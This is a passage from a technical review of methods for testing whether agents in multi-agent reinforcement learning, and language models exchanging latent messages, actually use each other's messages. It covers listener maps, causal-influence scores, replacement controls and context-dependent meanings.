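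The researchers rejected the idea that the speakers contributed equally because the drop declined steadily from the most to the least important speaker. But they had sorted the speakers by the size of the drop before averaging across teams, so the averages would decline even if the differences were due to chance. The size of the gap is better evidence, because with 1,000 rounds per test, chance would produce differences of a few percentage points, not 60.

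The 88% drop in the listener's return is hard to reconcile with the description of the test. The only listed total that five speakers can produce is 32, which gives each speaker two words. If the random replacement could be either word, it would match the original half the time, so the listener would do as well as usual in half the rounds and its return couldn't fall by more than 50%. An 88% drop is possible if the replacement was always the other word, or if it changed during the round. In the first case, the test measured the harm from a wrong word, which can be much greater than the loss from a missing one, because a listener that goes to the wrong half of the room does worse than one that searches all of it.

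Even the least important speaker mattered. The agents could choose from 32 messages, four times as many as they need in most layouts, but this spare capacity evidently didn't protect them against a single wrong word.

### How much weight the maps can bear

The performance results come from a very large number of runs, and performance levels off at points that agree with a count of routes anyone can check. There is much less evidence for the claims about what individual words mean. From about 180,000 experiments, Kajić and colleagues print speaker maps for 15 single-speaker teams and five two-speaker teams, and listener maps for one team. They call the two-speaker examples selected but don't say how they chose any of the maps. They also don't report how often regions were connected or how often two speakers chose different axes.

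Counting how often neighbouring squares have the same word could fill this gap. The Empty room has 36 pairs of neighbouring squares, leaving out the centre. If four words each cover a two-by-three block, the words match in 28 of those pairs, or 78%. If the same words were scattered at random, about 22% of pairs would match. Computing this percentage for every run would show whether the printed maps are typical, without anyone having to judge them by eye.

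The printed arrows also don't show whether the choices in a sweep are firm or near-ties. The researchers' English labels, such as "upper left room", are reasonable descriptions of the coloured areas on the speaker maps, but the experiments didn't test them against other descriptions that would fit the same squares.

### Later studies on small maps

*Over-communicate no more* (Kalinowska, Davoodi and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up co-written by Kajić, used 9×9 mazes with a goal in one of four corners. The listener saw either nothing or only the three squares ahead of it. In most experiments the speaker could send a new word at every step. The best teams settled on words with clear meanings, and some had two words for the same move. When the agents had memory, a speaker might repeat one word along the first corridor to announce the turn at its end.

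In another version, the speaker sent a single word at the start, which was repeated throughout, much as in the 2020 task. The speaker had five words for four goals, so it could have named each corner, but even the best teams distinguished only left from right and needed 12 steps where the shortest route takes nine. A listener that guesses between top and bottom would average 12 steps if each corner is three steps from the last junction, because a wrong guess adds six steps. Having enough words evidently doesn't guarantee that agents will learn to use them. With three-word messages, the best team could tell all four corners apart, but learning was slow.

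In another version, the listener had to stand still for a turn to receive a word. In a maze with two junctions, listeners that could see ahead asked for a word about 2.06 times per round. Their word maps were mostly blank except at the junctions, which makes them much easier to interpret than maps of agents that talk at every step without losing a turn.

A listener map is hardly needed when the listener sees only the signal. *Effective Communications* (2021) describes such a design, in which a guide directs a scout to treasure over a noisy channel. The scout responds to a given signal with the same move on every square, so a list of signals and moves describes its whole policy. One version had 128 possible signals and 16 moves. The learned code divided the signals very unevenly among the moves, whereas a standard error-correcting code would assign eight to each.

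Newer work puts more emphasis on repeated runs. Chauhan and Bera (2026), in *Emergence, Not Bandwidth*, trained 25 teams in which an aerial observer sent one of four symbols to a ground vehicle, whose goal lay in one of four sectors. The setting is a physics simulation rather than a grid, but the problem is similar. The teams succeeded about 98% of the time. Their symbols carried about as much information about the direction the vehicle needed to steer as about the sector containing its goal. A decoder fitted to one team's symbols identified the sector 53.5% of the time, compared with 44.5% for always guessing the most common one. Unlike the speaker in the 2020 task, this observer could change its symbol as the vehicle moved, so its symbols could work as steering instructions.

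Other recent studies provide less evidence about what words do. Zhang (2026), in *The Efficiency Attenuation Phenomenon*, also used a 5×5 grid, to argue that efficient cooperation doesn't require language-like symbols. Two agents started in different corners and had to stand on a treasure at the same time. They took 28.7 steps on average with a code they had learned and 43.2 with one the researcher had fixed. However, both agents could see the treasure, so each could have walked there and waited, which takes at most eight steps from a corner. Even with the learned code, they took more than three times as long, so they hadn't mastered the basic task. The study also had no comparison group without a channel, so it is unclear whether the learned words helped at all.

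Zhang counted the symbols and trained a classifier to predict an agent's situation from the symbol it sent. The classifier was right 58% of the time, against 25% by chance, so the symbols carried some information about the sender's situation. Zhang reports an entropy, a measure of how varied the symbols are, of 2.6 bits, but the maximum for four symbols is 2 bits. Two of the symbols made up 77% of use, which would put the true value below 1.8 bits. Zhang didn't replace any symbols or map the receiving agent's choices, so the study doesn't show how the symbols affected that agent's behaviour.

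Larger and more varied grids make maps harder to draw. In *Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning for Navigation via Structured State Abstraction*, Abdel-Aziz, Elbamby and colleagues (2023) gave two agents 1,024 symbols on a 15×15 grid and moved the obstacles every round. Agents with a channel learned to finish faster than agents without one, but the researchers left analysis of the code's properties to future work. A full set of listener maps would include 1,024 for every arrangement of obstacles and every view the agent might have.

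A map made in one layout may also be of little use in another. In the grid foraging task of *From Grunts to Lexicons* (2025), success fell from 96% to about 5% when the experimenters placed four obstacles in the centre. The test didn't show whether the agents had lost their way or misunderstood each other.

In *Toward Collaborative Reinforcement Learning Agents that Communicate Through Text-Based Natural Language*, Eloff and Engelbrecht (2021) avoided the problem of interpretation by fixing the vocabulary. Their agents guided each other through six 8×8 mazes with messages of up to four words, drawn from a list of 31 English words. The speaker first trained with a hand-written program that turned phrases such as "move up three blocks" into moves, so it earned reward only when its words matched their English meanings.

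## Whether the listener uses the word at all

A speaker map shows how a speaker chooses its words, and it would look the same if the listener ignored them. In the 25-square task, a map that groups neighbouring goals is still indirect evidence of listening, because only reward earned through the listener's moves could have produced that grouping. Many other speakers receive richer inputs, such as the goal's coordinates or a picture of the room. Nearby goals then give the speaker similar inputs, and even an untrained network will tend to send the same word for them, so connected regions can appear on the map without any influence from a listener.

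### Signalling and listening

Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, formally defined positive signalling and positive listening. An agent shows positive listening if at least one message from another agent makes it behave differently than a vector of zeros would. Most trained agents meet both definitions to some small degree, so it is more useful to measure how strongly they do. Lowe and colleagues reviewed the measures then in use and found that most captured signalling and only one was designed to capture listening.

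Cope and Schoots (2021), in *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods*, added a measure of how finely a listener distinguishes between words. Their measure, the sensitivity of a response, is the number of other words that would have produced a different response. Suppose there are four words, and on a certain square the listener goes left after word 1 and up after the other three. Its response to word 1 has a sensitivity of three. Its response to word 2 has a sensitivity of one, because only word 1 would have changed it.

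### Three measures with one formula

Three common measures all use the mutual information between words and actions:

I = Σ p(a,m) · ln [ p(a,m) / ( p(a) · p(m) ) ]

The sum runs over all actions a and words m, and p(a,m) is the probability that they occur together. The result is zero if words and actions are unrelated.

Speaker consistency (SC) measures signalling by applying the formula to the speaker's word and next action, using counts from many rounds. The speaker in the 25-square task has no moves, so goals would have to take the place of actions. If it used each of its four words for six of the 24 goals, it would score ln 4, or 1.39 nats, the maximum for four words. The score would be the same whether each word's six goals formed a block or were scattered around the room, and whether or not the listener used the words.

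Instantaneous coordination (IC) replaces the speaker's action with the listener's next action. It can miss real listening because opposite effects in different situations cancel out in the counts. A positive IC also seems insufficient as evidence of listening when both agents can see the same things, although Lowe and colleagues treat it as sufficient. If both see prey on the left, the speaker may send its word for "left" while the listener goes left because of what it sees. *Learning Emergent Discrete Message Communication for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (2021) has the same weakness because it measures positive listening by training a classifier to predict an agent's actions from the messages it received, without changing any messages.

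Causal influence of communication (CIC) avoids both problems because the researcher sets the word. The one-step version works like this:

1. Generate a new situation, with an observation for each agent.
2. Read off from the speaker's network the probability p(m) of each word.
3. Enter each word in turn into the listener's network, keep the rest of its input the same, and record the action probabilities π(a|x,m).
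4. Multiply these by p(m) to get p(a,m), and add over the words to get the listener's average policy π̄(a|x).
5. Calculate the mutual information for this situation.
6. Repeat for many situations and average the results.

For a single situation x, this gives

CIC(x) = Σ p(m) Σ π(a|x,m) · ln [ π(a|x,m) / π̄(a|x) ]

where the outer sum is over words and the inner one over actions. The inner sum is the divergence D(x,m) used for listener maps, so CIC is that divergence averaged over the words.

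The comparison is only fair if everything else that affects the listener stays the same. Jaques and colleagues point out that this includes the internal state of the network for an agent with memory. One-step CIC also misses cases where the listener stores a word and acts on it several moves later.

### Messages that carried information and changed nothing

Lowe and colleagues tested these measures on pairs of agents playing simple games. In each round, both agents saw two tables of payoffs, one for each agent, with new random numbers in every cell. One agent sent a word, the other replied, and then both acted at once. Sending a word carried no penalty. Each agent had two actions and four words, four actions and six words, or eight actions and ten words.

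The agents seemed to be communicating. Speaker consistency was well above the level for random words, and a plot of one pair's policies showed an agent clearly announcing its next action. The researchers then trained new pairs with a scrambled channel, which delivered a random word in place of the one sent. No agent's word could ever affect its partner, yet speaker consistency was about the same:

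| Training | 2×2 games | 4×4 games | 8×8 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.202 | 0.510 | 0.541 |
| Scrambled words | 0.198 | 0.487 | 0.597 |
| Word output left untrained | 0.171 | 0.428 | 0.686 |
| Separate networks for acting and speaking | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.020 |

Scrambling didn't cost the agents anything either. In the 2×2 games, their average reward was 1.42 with scrambled words and 1.43 without.

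The last two rows of the table suggest that the link between words and actions came from shared layers. Each agent normally used one network, whose shared layers led to one output for actions and another for words. For the agent to choose good actions, these layers had to sort situations by the action they called for. The word output used the same sorted information, so its words tended to vary with the actions even when its own connections were random and never trained. Using separate networks removed most of the link, although about a quarter of it remained in the 4×4 games. The same pattern appeared when agents remembered the previous five rounds.

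The agents had little reason to listen. When Lowe and colleagues trained classifiers to predict an agent's action, leaving out that agent's message barely reduced accuracy, because the payoffs both agents could see already provided most of the information. The games also weren't fully cooperative, since each agent had its own payoffs and the two shared only some interests.

The experiment therefore shows that signalling can occur without listening, but not how often this happens in cooperative teams. Lowe and colleagues don't claim that it is frequent. The cause they found can't apply to the 25-square task, where the speaker has no actions of its own and the listener can't see the goal. It is a bigger concern for teams in which every agent both moves and talks, because such agents often share layers between the two outputs.

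### The floor under the CIC scores

Lowe and colleagues also calculated CIC over 1,000 test games of each size:

| Game | Words | Lowest CIC | Average CIC | Games within 2% of the lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2×2 | 4 | 1.386 | 1.408 | 89.3% |
| 4×4 | 6 | 1.792 | 1.797 | 97.9% |
| 8×8 | 10 | 2.303 | 2.303 | 99.9% |

The lowest scores occur when changing the word has no effect, and they equal the natural logarithms of 4, 6 and 10, the numbers of words, whereas properly normalised mutual information would be zero. An average of 1.408 therefore does not indicate strong influence, and the apparent rise in scores with the size of the game does not indicate greater influence. An offset of exactly this size would appear if the calculation weighted all words equally and omitted the factor p(m) from the joint probability inside the logarithm.

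Readers should subtract this floor, whatever its origin. The average influence is then about 0.022 nats in the 2×2 games, or 3% of the 0.693 nats possible with two actions. It is about 0.005 nats in the 4×4 games and close to zero in the 8×8 games.

The percentages in the last column also need careful interpretation. In the 2×2 games, a score within 2% of the floor can still include up to 0.028 nats of influence. If half the words made an action 60% likely and the other half made it 40% likely, the influence would be only 0.020 nats, so the game would count as one where words had almost no effect. The average may also understate the effect of words in the 10.7% of games above the threshold. If all the influence came from those games, it would average about 0.2 nats in them, which is substantial.

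### A map of where words matter

The final step in calculating CIC is to average over situations. Without that step, each square has its own score, and a researcher can plot these scores as a map of where the words affect the listener's choice. In the earlier example with words A and B, the score is 0.253 nats on the square where the words change the listener's preferred move and zero on the other.

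An ideal listener in the Pong layout would hear four equally frequent words, each standing for one of the four routes. At the centre, it would go left for two words and right for the other two, so CIC would be ln 2, or 0.69 nats. At each junction, it would go up for one word and down for another, which again gives 0.69. On every other square, it would make the same next move for every word that could have brought it there, so CIC would be zero. The map would therefore be blank except for three squares, and its average would be low even though the words determine the listener's whole route.

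This example counts only the words that would bring the listener to each square. If all four words had equal weight at the left junction, and the two words for the right-hand routes made the listener turn back, the score there would rise to 1.04 nats. Most of the increase would be extrapolation, like the arrows on rarely visited squares.

Trained agents can show similarly uneven influence over time. Jaques and colleagues found that an agent's influence through messages was above its own average in less than 10% of time steps. Instantaneous coordination between agents was high when measured only in those steps. A researcher who averaged over whole episodes could have concluded that the agents hardly listened.

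A CIC map doesn't show which way a word directs the listener, or whether that direction helps. A listener that turned the wrong way at every junction would produce the same map as an ideal listener. The map is most useful next to the listener maps, because it marks the squares whose arrows are worth interpreting.

### What to put in the word's place

All of these tests replace the word with something else, and the choice of replacement determines what the result means.

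| Replacement | What a change in behaviour shows |
|---|---|
| Another word from the vocabulary | The listener tells these two words apart in this situation |
| A random word, or one from another round | The listener relies on the word matching the situation |
| Zeros | The listener reacts to losing the word, or to an input it has never seen |
| Random numbers, for continuous messages | The listener reacts to losing the content, or to unfamiliar numbers |

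Swapping in another real word is usually safest, since the listener was trained on every word. Scrambling is quicker to run, but as the five-speaker navigation test showed, a random draw may match the original word, and a wrong word can do more harm than a missing one.

When only the speaker has the information that the listener needs, the listener can depend almost completely on the word. The 2026 paper *Auditability Is Not One Property* reports a game of this kind with six training runs and 600,000 decisions. The listener was right 99.9% of the time with the true word, 50.3% with a shuffled one and 50.0% with none. Replacing the word while keeping the situation the same changed the probability of an action by 0.998 on average.

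Replacing the message with zeros is riskier. Lowe and colleagues do this in their definition of positive listening, but they warn that a network may fail on zeros merely because the input is unfamiliar, even if the messages never contained anything useful. Cope and Schoots make silence one of the available messages, which solves the problem if the agents encounter silence often enough in training.

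Continuous messages need more controls. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) replaces the real message with one of four alternatives: a message from another question, zeros, random numbers with the same mean and spread as real messages, or the listening agent's own message. Together, these help separate the effect of the message's content from the effects of receiving any vector, or one of a certain size. *LatBridge* (2026) replaces between 10% and 100% of a message with parts of another, which shows how the effect grows with the amount replaced. A completely mismatched message could give different results from no message, so researchers can't use the two baselines interchangeably.

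Any change of input is likely to change behaviour somewhat. In *Safe to Omit, Worth Omitting?* (2026), language models answered multiple-choice questions using another model's message. Giving them a message about a different question changed between 4% and 30% of their answers, depending on the models and the test. Rotating the answer options by one place also changed some answers. A study of whether a listener uses a message should therefore report how much behaviour changes when the message's content is irrelevant.

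Using a message can also make a listener's answer worse. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) gave language models no message, the original message or one with the opposite conclusion. When a model would have been right without a message, an incorrect message changed its answer in up to 32% of cases. In 94% of the harmful cases the researchers audited, the model had copied the wrong answer from the message.

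Reward is the natural test of whether listening helps. *Wireless Communication Enhanced Value Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures positive listening by the reward that agents gain when communication is on. For a fair comparison, Lowe and colleagues recommend training one set of agents with a channel and another without, because switching off the channel after training creates the same unfamiliar input as zeroing. A gain is strong evidence that the agents communicate, but the lack of one is weaker evidence that they don't, since agents may learn to coordinate equally well by other means.

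### Training agents to influence and to listen

Researchers have also used these measures as training goals. Jaques and colleagues rewarded speakers for influence in two games where agents collect apples and each agent does better by exploiting the others. They argued that influence through words should be useful to the listener, because the listener's actions earned only the game's ordinary reward and it could learn to ignore unhelpful words.

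Agents with the influence reward learned faster and collected more for most of training. In one game, the best results came from training the words on influence alone. Agents that were influenced more also tended to earn more. Across 100 experimental settings, the correlation was 0.67 in one game and 0.34 in the other. This fits the argument, but better-trained agents might both listen more and collect more apples, without one causing the other.

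In *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019) got no benefit from the influence reward in either of their tasks. In the simpler task, the speaker and listener each saw a handwritten digit, and the listener had to give the sum. With a fixed listener, the most influential word is the same whichever digit the speaker sees, so the speaker can maximise its influence without conveying anything about its digit.

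They tried two other training goals. The speaker's goal rewarded it for using all its words overall while being fairly consistent in each situation. The listener's goal rewarded it for acting differently because of the words, by minimising

L = −Σ | π(a|x) − π̄(a|x′) |

where the sum is over actions, x is everything the listener has observed and received, and x′ is the same history without the messages. To estimate the policy without messages, they put zeros in place of the words and trained the network to predict the listener's usual policy from that input. This gave the zeros a learned meaning, which avoids the usual problem with zeroing.

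The second task, Treasure Hunt, had one agent that could find treasure but not reach it and another that could reach it but had trouble finding it. The table shows the share of 50 runs in which useful communication developed:

| Training | Adding digits | Treasure Hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward only | 0% | 28% |
| Speaker's goal added | 98% | 84% |
| Listener's goal added | 88% | 64% |
| Both added | 100% | 94% |

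These tasks were fully cooperative, so the first row shows that agents with shared interests may still ignore each other's words. Eccles and colleagues explain how agents can get stuck in this state. If the speaker's words are nearly random, the listener does best to ignore them, and the speaker then gains nothing by making them more informative.

The researchers also tested directly whether the listener responded to a symbol. In a typical successful Treasure Hunt pair, one symbol meant a 75% chance that the treasure was in the rightmost tunnel. When the researchers sent that symbol constantly, the collecting agent reached the tunnel after 36 steps on average, compared with 101 steps with normal messages. This is good evidence that the symbol affected the collector, but the comparison may exaggerate the effect. With normal messages, the treasure was often in another tunnel, so the collector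 had less reason to go to the rightmost one. Sending a different symbol constantly would have been a better control.

Training agents to listen also changes how to interpret their CIC scores. Eccles and colleagues note that most ways of making actions depend on words don't help with the task. If training directly rewarded a listener for reacting to words, a high score shows that the training worked, and whether the reactions are useful has to be judged from the task reward.

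Later work has used variants of this idea. In *Inference-Based Deterministic Messaging For Multi-Agent Communication* (Bhatt and Buro, 2021), the speaker chooses the word that would best help a listener infer what the speaker saw. Unlike an influence reward, this ties the word to the speaker's information. The agents found the best policy in nearly all runs of simple signalling games. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning via Communicative World Models* (2025) reports that removing an influence objective almost doubled the number of interactions agents needed to reach the same performance.

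### An audit of messages between language models

The same questions now apply to language models that send each other hidden vectors instead of text. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (July 2026) tested two sizes of the Qwen3 model on school mathematics (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH-500) and science questions (ARC-Challenge). The listener answered each question under four conditions: with no message, the speaker's message about that question, the speaker's message about another question from the same test, or a message the listener generated for itself using a similar amount of computation. Everything else about the listener stayed the same.

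The design splits the overall effect of a message into two parts. One is the effect of receiving a message about the wrong question instead of none. The other is the further effect of having the right question's content. In percentage points of accuracy, the results were:

| Test and model size | Overall effect | Wrong question's message | Right content |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, 4B | −1.00 | −6.17 | +5.17 |
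| School mathematics, 8B | +1.67 | +3.96 | −2.29 |
| Competition mathematics, 4B | +15.00 | +8.33 | +6.67 |
| Competition mathematics, 8B | +10.00 | +8.13 | +1.88 |
| Science, 4B | −0.63 | −2.97 | +2.34 |
| Science, 8B | 0.00 | −1.56 | +1.56 |

The smaller model benefited from the content of its messages, but receiving a message at all did slightly more harm, so the overall effect in the first row makes it look as if the model ignored them. In competition mathematics, the larger model gained 10 points from communication, but it still gained about eight when the message was about a different problem.

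A message doesn't always have to come from a second agent to be useful. On school mathematics, the smaller model did two points better with its own message than with the speaker's, although that difference could be chance. But on competition mathematics, the larger model did 10 points better with the speaker's message than with its own, and with its own it was no more accurate than with no message.

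The audit also measured how far each message shifted the probabilities of the first piece of text in the listener's answer, much as CIC does for an agent's next move. Larger shifts didn't reliably go with better answers, and in some runs accuracy clearly improved even though the shifts were small. The first piece of a long answer may be a poor guide to its conclusion, just as one-step CIC can miss a word's effect on a later turn.

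The samples were small. The larger model answered only 40 competition problems, so its 10-point gain amounts to four problems. The effect of the right content was statistically clear for the smaller model in both kinds of mathematics, though only barely for competition problems, where the 95% interval ran from 0.42 to 12.50 points. For the larger model, the intervals were too wide to show whether the right content helped, harmed or made no practical difference.

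## Words whose effect depends on the listener's situation

A word can have a strong effect on a listener that varies with the listener's location. For example, in Kajić and colleagues' listener maps for the open room, the arrows for a single word pointed in different directions on different squares.

Suppose a listener is in a corridor of five squares, numbered from left to right, with treasure either on the middle square or on both end squares. The speaker sees where the treasure is and sends word A for the middle or word B for the ends. On square 2, the listener should go right after A and left after B. On square 4, it should go left after A and right after B. Each word always stands for the same fact about the treasure, but the best move depends on where the listener is.

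### How opposite effects cancel out

Sun and colleagues use an example with this structure to introduce RAVEN, their method for designing codes. It has two possible speaker observations, two listener situations and two actions. Applied to the corridor, it gives these centred action values (each action's value minus the average over actions), with going right listed before going left:

| Listener's position | Treasure in the middle (word A) | Treasure at the ends (word B) |
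|---|---|---|
| Square 2 | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) |
| Square 4 | (−1, 1) | (1, −1) |
| Average | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

The listener always goes the right way when the speaker uses a different word for each case. If the speaker used one word for both, as the averages suggest it could without loss, the listener's best estimate on either square would be (0, 0). That is off by 1 for each action, a squared error of 2, and the listener would have to guess which way to go.

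Someone trying to interpret the code can make the same mistake by pooling the counts from both squares. If the listener is on each square equally often, it goes right half the time after A and half the time after B. The pooled counts then show no link between word and move, so instantaneous coordination would be zero, even though the word determines the move on each square.

Partial cancellation can be more misleading. If the listener is on square 2 three-quarters of the time, it goes right 75% of the time after A and 25% after B. A researcher might conclude that A means "right", which is wrong whenever the listener is on square 4.

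### How the listener completes the message

The speaker in the corridor doesn't need the listener's position. It reports one fact, and the listener combines that fact with its own position to choose a move. Sun and colleagues compare this to Wyner–Ziv coding, a 1976 method for compressing data by leaving out what the receiver can fill in from related information it already has.

A word about the treasure works for listeners in different places at once, whereas an order such as "go left" would be right for only some of them. Sun and colleagues tested this by training a speaker with one listener and then using the same code with two, four or six listeners. The average return fell by at most 0.22, from −7.70 to −7.92.

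The situation can also settle what an ambiguous word refers to. *Context-dependent communication under environmental constraints* (2023) describes a version of Lewis's game in which words are ambiguous out of context but communication is still almost perfectly accurate. For example, a word for both "cup" and "spoon" causes no confusion if only one of them is on the table. The speaker in that model seemed to need to know the context, unlike the speaker in the corridor. The listener didn't always need to work out which meaning applied, because the environment could limit its choices. A dictionary of such a code would make the words look much more ambiguous than they are in use.

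In a task from Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, the correct response to every word changes with the situation. Two agents each have a private state (0, 1 or 2) and a context number from 0 to 5. At each step, an agent must respond to its partner's state with

action = (partner's state + own context + time step) mod 3

where "mod 3" means the remainder after dividing by 3. If a word shows that the partner's state is 1 and the listener's context is 0, the correct action is 1 at step 0, 2 at step 1 and 0 at step 2. All six contexts are equally likely, so a perfect listener would take each action a third of the time after every word. A pooled table would show no effect at all. Yet the agents chose this action correctly 91% of the time with messages and 33% without, which is the rate for guessing.

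Wu and Xiao also tested the agents with context numbers that never appeared in training. The listener still got its partner's state from the words and held it in memory, but it chose the correct action only about as often as it would by chance. A researcher who looked only at actions in these contexts could wrongly conclude that the listener had learned nothing from the words.

Peters and colleagues note that measures of positive listening don't test whether a listener does more than follow instructions. A response that changes appropriately with the situation is some evidence that the listener does.

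### Evidence from RAVEN

RAVEN chooses a meaning for each of four symbols. One version does this before the agents learn to use the code. In that version, a "teacher" network with access to all the agents' information first estimates the listener's action values. The method then sorts the speaker's observations into 12 types and the listener's situations into 12 conditions, and records the average centred values for each combination.

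Next, it checks all 611,501 ways of dividing the 12 types among four symbols. Each symbol's target is a set of centred values for every listener condition. The method measures how far each type's values are from the target in the same condition before adding up the errors, so opposite preferences in different conditions can't cancel. The speaker learns the best code and stops changing, and the listener learns to act on it using everything it can observe.

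Sun and colleagues tested variants of this method on a navigation task in which each of two agents knew only its partner's goal. They trained each variant ten times. Returns closer to zero are better:

| Variant | Average return | Share of communication gain lost |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | −9.45 | 0% |
| Listener conditions grouped without weighting | −13.54 | 42% |
| Listener conditions based on its whole observation | −16.99 | 77% |
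| Values averaged over listener situations | −17.63 | 83% |
| No messages | −19.27 | 100% |

Averaging over the listener's situations removed most of the benefit of communication and did worse than the full method in all ten runs. But taking everything the listener saw into account was almost as bad. Sun and colleagues explain that the four symbols then encode distinctions that don't affect the listener's decision. The full method gives more weight to features that change the gaps between the listener's action values.

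They also developed a version that learns without a teacher and tested it on a predator-prey game. Three agents had to reach the same target on a 5×5 grid within 20 steps, and each could see only one square away. They succeeded 96.0% of the time, compared with 53.2% for the same learner without communication. The gain is large but uncertain, with a 95% interval of 15.5 to 70.2 percentage points over five runs. This result is weaker evidence about context than the 83% loss, because the comparison learner had no messages, while the 83% loss comes from changing how the method treats the listener's situation.

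That figure measures how much worse a code becomes when its designer relies on averages, not how much a reader of an existing code would miss. Still, it shows that the distinctions lost in averaging can account for most of a code's usefulness, even in a simple navigation task. Agents can learn such distinctions without RAVEN. As Sun and colleagues point out, methods such as DIAL train the speaker through the listener's errors, which already depend on the listener's situation. Interpreters should therefore expect context-dependent words even in codes that nobody designed to have them.

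### What a table of actions can hide

Hill, Koh and Jishnuanandh (2025), in *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts*, interpreted a learned code using a pooled table. Two agents on a 6×6 grid had to reach two different goals, and each sent the other a 0 or a 1 at every step. In this experiment, both agents could see the whole grid. The table shows how often each agent took each action after receiving each message:

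| Agent and message received | Stay | Left | Right | Up | Down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1, message 0 | 31.47% | 16.98% | 19.21% | 13.54% | 18.80% |
| Agent 1, message 1 | 33.95% | 22.86% | 14.76% | 4.53% | 23.90% |
| Agent 2, message 0 | 13.04% | 21.61% | 38.08% | 22.83% | 4.44% |
| Agent 2, message 1 | 13.81% | 24.55% | 29.18% | 24.75% | 7.71% |

Agent 1 moved up three times as often after receiving 0 from Agent 2 as after receiving 1. Hill and colleagues took this as a sign that the messages systematically influenced Agent 1. However, Agent 2 may have sent 0 more often when there was a goal above Agent 1. Agent 1 could see that goal itself, so it might have moved up regardless of the message.

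A message could also have a strong effect that doesn't show up in the table. Hill and colleagues suggest that 0 might come to mean "I am targeting the first goal". The listener should then go to the other goal, which could be in any direction because the positions are random. Its moves would be spread about equally over all directions after either message, even if the message always determined which goal it chose. Similarly, Agent 1 stayed put about a third of the time after either message, but a message could still make it wait in some situations and move in others.

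Another possible explanation for the agents' success is that they learned a simple rule that needs no messages, in which Agent 1 takes the lower goal and Agent 2 the upper one. After either message, Agent 1 went down more often than up, while Agent 2 went up far more often than down, even though random positions favour neither direction. The rule would also fit a second test, in which Hill and colleagues replaced every message with 0 and success fell only from 89.4% to 88.6%. That test may understate the messages' effect, though, because any message that was already 0 stayed the same.

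A listener map could help decide between these explanations. With the goals and Agent 2 fixed, it would show whether changing the message made Agent 1 head for a different goal.

### What a flat map leaves out

A listener map shows each square separately, but it either averages over any other information the listener has or holds it fixed. This isn't a problem in the 25-square task, where the listener's only inputs are its location and one unchanging word. In many other tasks, it can lead to a wrong interpretation.

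In Hill and colleagues' game, the right move depends on where the other agent and the two goals are. The other agent can be on any of 36 squares and the goals on any of 630 pairs of squares, which makes 22,680 combinations. Each combination would need its own map for each message. The agents also received their last four observations, so even these maps would leave out some of their input.

Suppose a word always makes a robot turn left. If a researcher makes a map with the robot facing north, every arrow on it will point west, and the word will seem to mean "west". If the map averages over all four facing directions, the arrows will cancel out and the word will seem to do nothing.

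Wu and Xiao corrupted one of the speaker's messages and measured how much its next message improved the listener's later accuracy. The improvement was 25 percentage points when the error came at step 1, 8 points at step 2 and about 1 point at step 3. By step 3, the listener had usually already learned the speaker's state from earlier messages. The speaker was also less likely to send a correction after a later error, which probably explains part of the decline. A map made with the listener's memory empty could therefore overstate a word's effect later in a round.

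In the navigation task of *Interpretation of Emergent Communication in Heterogeneous Collaborative Embodied Agents*, the researchers sent the navigator random messages whenever its goal was in view, and its overall performance didn't change. The same messages mattered when the goal was out of sight, but a map that combined the two cases would show only a moderate effect.

### Finding the situations that matter

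The simplest remedy is to map each word separately for each value of the missing variable, so four words and four facing directions take 16 maps. Memory is harder to handle because it has too many possible states to map each one. A researcher can instead save the listener's memory at many points in normal play and change only the latest word. It is best to keep the listener in the position where each memory was saved, since a memory of walking up the left corridor makes little sense for an agent in the right-hand room.

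Another option is to draw the map from the agent's point of view, with its facing direction always at the top. The robot's word then has the same "turn left" arrow in every situation. But a word that means "go to the north door" would be simpler on an ordinary map, because the turn it calls for depends on which way the robot is facing. Drawing both maps is worthwhile because it shows which has the more consistent arrows.

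When there are too many variables to try one by one, a researcher can group situations by what the word does in them. Statisticians have a similar problem with curves that show how a model's prediction changes with one input, averaged over all the others. *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (2013) gives an example in which raising one input by 1 lowers the outcome by 5 if a second input is negative and raises it by 5 otherwise. In the averaged curves, neither input seems to matter. The paper proposes drawing a separate curve for each observation.

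*VINE* (2019) goes further by grouping curves with similar slopes. As *REPID* (2022) explains, it then uses a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions, to describe which cases belong to each group. The same approach could work for words:

1. Collect situations from normal play, including the listener's location, memory, facing direction and view.
2. In each situation, calculate the word's shift from the listener's average policy.
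3. Group situations in which the shifts are similar.
4. Use a decision tree to describe each group.
5. Draw a separate map for each group.

In the corridor, word A raises the probability of going right by 0.5 on square 2 and lowers it by 0.5 on square 4. Grouping would separate the two squares, and the tree would distinguish the groups by whether the listener is left or right of the middle.

A score can show whether such grouping is needed. *Effector* (2024), a software package for these statistical methods, reports how much each average curve hides. For a word m, a similar score would be

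H(m) = Σ [ s(a|x,m) − s̄(a|m) ]² / Σ s(a|x,m)²

where s(a|x,m) is the shift for action a in situation x, s̄(a|m) is its average over situations, and both sums run over all situations and actions. The score is 0 if the word has the same effect everywhere and 1 if its effects cancel completely. In the corridor it is 1 if the listener is on squares 2 and 4 equally often, and 0.75 if it is on square 2 three-quarters of the time. Within each group it is 0, so each group's map would hide nothing. The score is undefined for a word that never has any effect.

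The descriptions of the groups also need checking. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) warns that when two inputs are closely related, a method of this kind may split the data on either one. For example, a robot may nearly always face west in the left corridor and east in the right one. A tree could then split on the robot's facing direction even though its location is what changes the word's effect. To tell the two apart, the researcher can turn the robot to face east in the left corridor and test the word again. The robot will have had little practice in that position, so a clear result is more informative than a confused one.

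## Whether two agents mean the same thing by a word

A listener map describes one agent. Whether a word has a shared meaning depends on how several agents use it, and a researcher can check this at three levels:

- Success: when one agent sends a word, its partner takes the right action.
- Listener agreement: two agents that receive the same word in the same situation take the same action.
- Self-understanding: an agent that receives a word takes the action it needs its partner to take when it sends that word itself.

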